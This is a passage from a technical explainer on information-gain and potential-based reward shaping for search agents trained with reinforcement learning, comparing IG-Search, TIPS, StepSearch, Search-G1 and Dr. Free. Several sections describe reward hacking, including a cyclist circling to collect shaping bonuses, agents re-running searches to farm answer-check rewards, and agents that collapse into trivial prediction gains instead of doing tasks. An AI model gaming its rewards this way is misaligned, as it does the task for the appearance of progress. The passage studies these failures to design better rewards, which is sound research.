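IG-Search's usual baseline uses random documents with random summaries. Liang and colleagues also trained agents with three other baselines. They report those agents' accuracy but not their gains, so most of the last column is an estimate.

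| Baseline context | Average exact match | Gain for the Eiffel query |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents, random summary | 0.430 | -0.24 (measured) |
| Random documents, original summary | 0.428 | Probably between -0.42 and -0.24 |
| Lowest-ranked results for the same query | 0.414 | Probably closer to zero |
| No documents or summary | 0.403 | Probably still negative |

With the retrieved documents in the context, the log-likelihood of "1889" is -0.42 regardless of the baseline. The gain is positive only if the model assigns the answer a probability below about 0.66 per token in the baseline context. A model that remembers the date will usually assign it a higher probability.

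Keeping the original summary in the baseline should make the problem worse, because the summary gives 1889 as the completion date and the baseline then contains the answer. The summary for the Wundt question likewise names Maximilian Wundt, so most of the gain of 1.72 should disappear. Yet the agent trained this way was just as accurate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the summary in the baseline hardly matters. Large changes in the size of the gains may also have little effect on training, and the gains from this run would help to show whether that is true.

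The lowest-ranked results for the Eiffel query might describe other towers and give other dates. If stray dates caused the negative gain, they would now lower the baseline too, and the gain would move towards zero. But the overlap in topic also shrinks the gain on questions where the search helped, and Liang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to this. With an empty baseline, accuracy fell most on questions that need several lookups. They suggest that the bias from the empty baseline's shorter context adds up across searches.

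Another possible fix is to divide each gain by the maximum gain possible for that query. Paris would then score 0.46 and Wundt 0.49, so the thirteenfold difference between these two good queries would nearly disappear. But the Eiffel query would score -1.33, because its loss of 0.24 exceeds its maximum gain of 0.18. This division magnifies trivial losses more when the model is surer of the answer.

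### A different scoring model

CIGPO scores documents with a frozen copy of the model from before training. This changes little for the Eiffel query, because if the copy already knows the date, a document still can't raise the probability of the correct answer by much.

Freezing matters more for facts that the policy learns during training. If a document initially raises an answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.80, the gain is 2.08. Once the policy has learned the answer, it might assign 0.80 without the document and 0.90 with it. The gain would then be only 0.12 if computed with the policy's probabilities, but still 2.08 if computed with the frozen copy's.

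Dou found that the total gain averaged 4.06 in rollouts that ended correctly and 2.10 in the others. This suggests that the frozen scorer's gains are informative, but Dou did not train a version with the current policy as scorer, so we can't tell from this work whether freezing helps.

A scorer with no information about the Eiffel Tower would give the query a large positive gain. In principle, a scorer chosen for its lack of information could measure how well documents inform a newcomer, which is closer to query quality. But even small models can recall famous dates, and using a scorer that differs from the policy may cause other problems.

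*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of such problems. TIPS rewards each turn for the rise in a teacher model's log-likelihood of a correct answer. The teacher is normally a recent copy of the policy. The paper's experiments use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), in which a second network, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come. PPO uses the difference between the actual and predicted totals as the advantage, so it does not need to compare a group of rollouts. The table gives average exact match with different teachers.

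| Policy in training | No gain reward | Copy of the policy | Qwen3-4B trained with TIPS | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 41.7% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.1% | 48.4% | 45.9% | 43.0% |

For the 7-billion-parameter policy, using either foreign teacher gave much worse results than using no gain reward. Xie and colleagues conclude that the teacher's behaviour has to resemble the policy's, because a document that helps one model may not help another. The scale of the reward could also explain the results, since a foreign teacher may produce larger gains and they kept the other settings fixed. But when they deliberately made the gain reward too large, the change in accuracy ranged from a 3.4% fall to a 3.1% rise, far from the 20% losses in the first row.

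An out-of-date copy did less harm. In runs of 500 steps, refreshing the teacher about every 200 steps worked best. Never refreshing it gave lower accuracy, but still higher than training without the gain reward.

TIPS also handles alternative answers better than IG-Search because it adds up the probabilities of all accepted answers before taking the logarithm. In the earlier example of "Netherlands" and "Holland", this changes the gain from -0.77 to +0.03, which correctly reflects that the model became slightly more likely to be right.

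### Rewards that cancel out

The teacher in TIPS would still record a loss if the Eiffel documents lowered the probability it assigns to 1889. TIPS returns that loss later in the same rollout, using an older technique called potential-based shaping.

Shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent, can go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with a bonus for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. Klassen recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) that the cyclist rode in circles around the starting point, because part of each circle earned the bonus.

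Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and equals 1 without discounting. They proved that the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, other kinds of added reward can make a worse policy optimal.

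A cyclist who rides in a circle returns to the same potential, so the rewards for approaching the goal and the penalties for leaving it cancel. The same cancellation occurs over a whole rollout. Take no discounting, and let $S_k$ be the context after turn $k$ of a rollout that ends at turn $K$. The extra rewards from turn $k$ onwards add up to

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}\big[\Phi(S_j) - \Phi(S_{j-1})\big] = \Phi(S_K) - \Phi(S_{k-1}).$$

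If the potential at the end is always zero, only $-\Phi(S_{k-1})$ remains. This term depends only on the agent's state before turn $k$, so it cannot change which action is best.

TIPS uses the teacher's log-likelihood of a correct answer as the potential, and Xie and colleagues set it to zero at the end of the rollout. The table applies this to two familiar questions, using the log-likelihoods from IG-Search as potentials and leaving out the weight that TIPS puts on the extra reward.

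| Question and behaviour | Reward for searching | Reward for the final turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower: search, then answer | -0.24 | +0.42 | +0.18 |
| Eiffel Tower: answer at once | none | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Wundt: search, then answer | +1.72 | +1.82 | +3.54 |
| Wundt: answer at once | none | +3.54 | +3.54 |

The Eiffel search lowers the agent's reward by 0.24, and the agent gets that amount back when it answers. Searching and not searching earn the same total, so the misleading gain gives the agent no reason to avoid the search. IGPO's turn-by-turn gains also telescope, but IGPO doesn't return the 0.24 at the end, so its raw gains total -0.24 for the rollout that searches and zero for the one that does not.

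Because of the cancellation, the words of even a good query receive no net credit for the gain the query produces, if training follows the formula exactly. On the Wundt question, the query earns 1.72, and the final turn then earns 1.72 less than it would have without the search. A perfect critic would predict all of the extra reward, so the advantages would be the same as without that reward.

Any improvement from TIPS must therefore arise because learning is imperfect. The extra rewards may help the critic estimate how promising a rollout is, or make the updates less noisy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 8.9% to 17.1% on Musique, but only from 63.7% to 64.3% on TriviaQA. The runs with PPO alone also got worse late in training, particularly on questions that need several lookups, so part of the difference is that TIPS avoided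 this decline.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. It holds for any fixed potential, including one computed by Llama3.1-8B, but using that model as the teacher reduced the Qwen2.5-7B policy's accuracy by more than a fifth. Shaping the reward with a potential also preserves any fault in the outcome reward, including its failure to discourage needless searches.

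### Steps that void the guarantee

The gains have to cancel exactly, and several common processing steps prevent this. Consider an agent whose searches change the potential and then bring it back to where it began. The raw gains add up to zero, but the processed ones may not:

- Unequal scaling: gains of -0.8 and +0.8 become -0.08 and +0.8 if penalties count for a tenth. The agent earns 0.72 for going in a circle.
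- A dead zone: gains of -0.4, -0.4 and +0.8 become 0, 0 and +0.8 with a threshold of 0.5. The agent earns 0.8.

IG-Search uses both steps, but it has no guarantee for them to break. It measures each search's gain against a new random baseline, so the gains do not telescope. Each query receives only its own gain, and later gains do not offset it.

Negative gains help in TIPS and hurt in IG-Search, possibly because a penalty in TIPS is temporary, while in IG-Search the agent can avoid it only by not searching. Counting negative gains in full reduced IG-Search's accuracy to 0.391. When Xie and colleagues discarded negative gains in TIPS, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 35.2%, below the 37.3% of PPO without any gain reward.

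Group normalisation also breaks the cancellation. IGPO subtracts the group's average gain from each turn's gain, so a rollout with more turns has the average subtracted more times. Suppose the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. One search with a gain of 1.0 has a normalised total of +1. Two searches with gains of 0.5 each bring the model to the same confidence, but their normalised total is zero.

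Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further problem. Wang (2026) studied it in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using agents that do household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned an extra reward when their predictions of the next observation improved. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per rollout, compared with 10 for completing the task. Even so, the runs that kept the reward under ordinary GRPO normalisation ended with almost perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks.

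Some algebra explains why such a small reward had so much influence. If every rollout in a group fails, rollout $i$ has a reward of $C + \lambda s_i$, where $C$ is the same for all of them, $s_i$ is its total improvement in prediction and $\lambda$ is the weight on that improvement. The normalised advantage is

$$\frac{(C + \lambda s_i) - (C + \lambda \bar{s})}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s},$$

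where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation of $s_i$. The weight cancels. Wang tried weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agents collapsed every time. (The agents also lost reward for invalid actions, so the cancellation is exact only when differences in prediction dominate.) Removing the division by the standard deviation, and nothing else, brought performance back to the level of training without the extra reward.

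The algebra also holds if $C$ is the reward for success, as it is when every rollout answers a known question correctly. But the collapse may not occur in search agents, because Wang's agents could make their surroundings predictable by doing very little, and a search agent has no equally easy way to make the gold answer more probable.

The 1999 theorem did not cover Wang's reward, because its potential depended on the agent's own predictions and changed as the agent learned. IGPO has the same weakness, since the policy scores its own documents. TIPS limits this weakness by holding the teacher fixed between refreshes.

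### Scoring the documents instead of the reader

A reward that never consults the model's probabilities cannot depend on what the model knows. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, compare the retrieved documents with a set of reference documents that contain the facts needed for the question. They measure similarity by the words that two texts share, giving more weight to rare words, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question with $n$ reference documents, the reward for search $t$ is

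$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(c_{i,t} - m_i,\, 0) \;-\; P_t.$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the best match to reference document $i$ among the new results, $m_i$ is the best match from earlier searches, and $P_t$ is the share of the new results that the agent has already retrieved.

Suppose the reference document for the Eiffel question is the article on the tower, and the search returns a passage with a similarity of 0.7 to that article. The query earns 0.7 whether or not the model remembered the date. Repeating the query would earn -1, because the match does not improve and every result has already been returned.

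StepSearch also scores the wording of the query. At the end of a rollout, the agent earns a bonus for the overlap between its queries and reference keywords. If the keywords were "Eiffel Tower completion date", the query "Eiffel Tower completion year" would have an overlap of 0.75. This bonus measures query quality directly, but it gives lower scores to good queries that use other words. It also requires a set of keywords for every question, which StepSearch generated with GPT-4o.

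This reward avoids the error caused by the model's memory, but its penalty for repeats can punish a useful search. Suppose a question has two reference documents and the agent has found one. Its next search returns the other, along with two documents it has already seen. Even if the new document matches perfectly, the search earns 1/2 for coverage and loses 2/3 for repetition, a total of -0.17.

StepSearch also rewards needless searches. Its format rules require at least one search, and answers that break them earn nothing, so an agent that correctly answers "1889" from memory gets no answer reward. With a 3-billion-parameter model, StepSearch scored 18.1% on Musique, compared with 8.1% for Search-R1. But StepSearch was trained on questions from Musique, which gives it an advantage on that benchmark, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training data.

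A simpler method is to check only whether the retrieved text contains the gold answer. Xie and colleagues tested a version that gives 0.10 for a search that runs without error and another 0.15 if the results contain an accepted answer, before any rescaling. The Eiffel query would receive the full 0.25 each time it was run, so running it four times would earn 1.00, as much as a correct answer.

The check also accepts accidental matches because it looks for the answer as a string of letters anywhere in the text. If the answer is "no", a result that contains "known" passes.

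These rewards performed poorly. For the 3-billion-parameter model, adding the answer check lowered average exact match from 30.2% to 28.2% with PPO and from 30.9% to 26.4% with GRPO. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with the check often collapsed. Xie and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but a plausible one is that an agent can collect the reward again with each search. IG-Search applies its own answer check to the summaries and counts the result toward the reward for the whole rollout, and its training was stable.

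One way to avoid rewarding needless searches is to multiply the reward by an estimate of how much the question needed a search. *Search-G1* (2026) multiplies a bonus for correct answers that rely on the retrieved documents by such an estimate. The estimate for the Eiffel question should be close to zero, so the query would receive almost no bonus and no penalty.

Group normalisation can undo this as well. If every rollout searches, answers correctly and earns the same reward apart from the bonus, the factor scales all the differences between rewards equally. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor, as it did the weight in Wang's experiments. A factor of 0.05 would have almost the same effect as a factor of 1, and only a factor of exactly zero would switch the bonus off. When other rewards differ between the rollouts, the factor keeps some of its influence.

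### Rewarding questions instead of searches

In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the gain to judge training questions instead of queries. They train two models together, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that learns to answer them by searching. The proposer is rewarded for the gain, while the solver gets an ordinary outcome reward.

For a question that should take one search, the gain is the answer's log-likelihood with the search results minus its log-likelihood without them. If we reuse the IG-Search figures, "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" has a gain of -0.24. Dr. Free replaces negative gains with zero, so the proposer earns only a small reward for correct formatting. That is the right result because the question would teach the solver little about searching.

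For questions that should take several searches, Dr. Free gives the proposer a chain of linked facts from a knowledge graph and a Wikipedia passage for each entity in the chain. The gain is then

$$g = \ell(a^* \mid \text{all passages}) - \max_{b}\, \ell(a^* \mid b),$$

where $b$ ranges over the shortcuts by which a model might avoid combining the passages. These are answering closed-book, reading only the starting passage, searching once with the question itself, and reading any one passage from the chain.

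Suppose the answer has a log-likelihood of -0.4 with all the passages, -0.6 with the starting passage alone, and -2.5 closed-book. The gain over closed-book answering would be 2.1, but it falls to 0.2 when the baseline is the best shortcut, because the starting passage alone makes the answer almost as likely as all the passages do. A final step compresses large gains so that the reward never exceeds 3.

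Discarding negative gains is much safer in Dr. Free than in TIPS, because the proposer does not collect a series of gains that should cancel out, and it cannot avoid a penalty by searching less. Normalisation also does less damage than in IGPO. Dr. Free compares a question with others that should take the same number of searches, so a question the model can already answer scores lower than one it cannot. IGPO compares rollouts on the same question, so the model's prior knowledge does not help rank them.

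The scoring model is the untrained model in the first round and the previous round's solver after that. As the solver learns more facts, questions about them stop earning the reward. But a question may still earn the reward if the solver has to reason before it can answer from memory.

Qian and colleagues designed Dr. Free after examining Dr. Zero, an earlier system that rewards the proposer for questions the solver finds difficult. When they reran Dr. Zero with two models, rewarding difficulty did not ensure that the questions meant to need several searches actually required several documents. With Qwen2.5-3B, the proposer wrote all but one of 20,201 such questions without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the starting passage. With Qwen3-4B, it wrote 84.7% without searching, and 83.9% of the answers were in the starting passage.

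They then had a language model try to answer 100 questions from each system using only the shortcuts. The middle column shows a version of Dr. Free that keeps the knowledge graph but rewards difficulty.

| Share of questions answerable by | Dr. Zero | Knowledge graph, difficulty reward | Dr. Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 17% | 48% | 5% |
| The starting passage | 81% | 20% | 3% |
| One search | 65% | 45% | 2% |
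| Any single part of the chain | 88% | 51% | 5% |

The knowledge graph made the starting passage less revealing, but nearly half the questions could still be answered without any documents. The gain reward removed most of these questions. The test covers the same shortcuts that Dr. Free trains against and no others.

Solvers trained on Dr. Free's questions also averaged 1.7 to 9.5 points higher than Dr. Zero's, across five models, on benchmarks that need several lookups. Qwen2.5-3B improved the most, but it did slightly worse than with Dr. Zero on two of the three single-lookup benchmarks and equally well on the third. Training the proposer was at least seven times faster per update, because the solver no longer had to attempt each question repeatedly.

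The main weakness of this reward is that someone has to list the shortcuts in advance. Without the closed-book comparison, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 37.5% to 33.0%. Leaving out the starting passage instead lowered it to 31.6%, and leaving out the individual passages lowered it to 32.1%. All three scores are below the 34.3% that the difficulty reward achieved with the same knowledge graph, so a gain measured against an incomplete list of shortcuts can be worse than the reward it was meant to replace.
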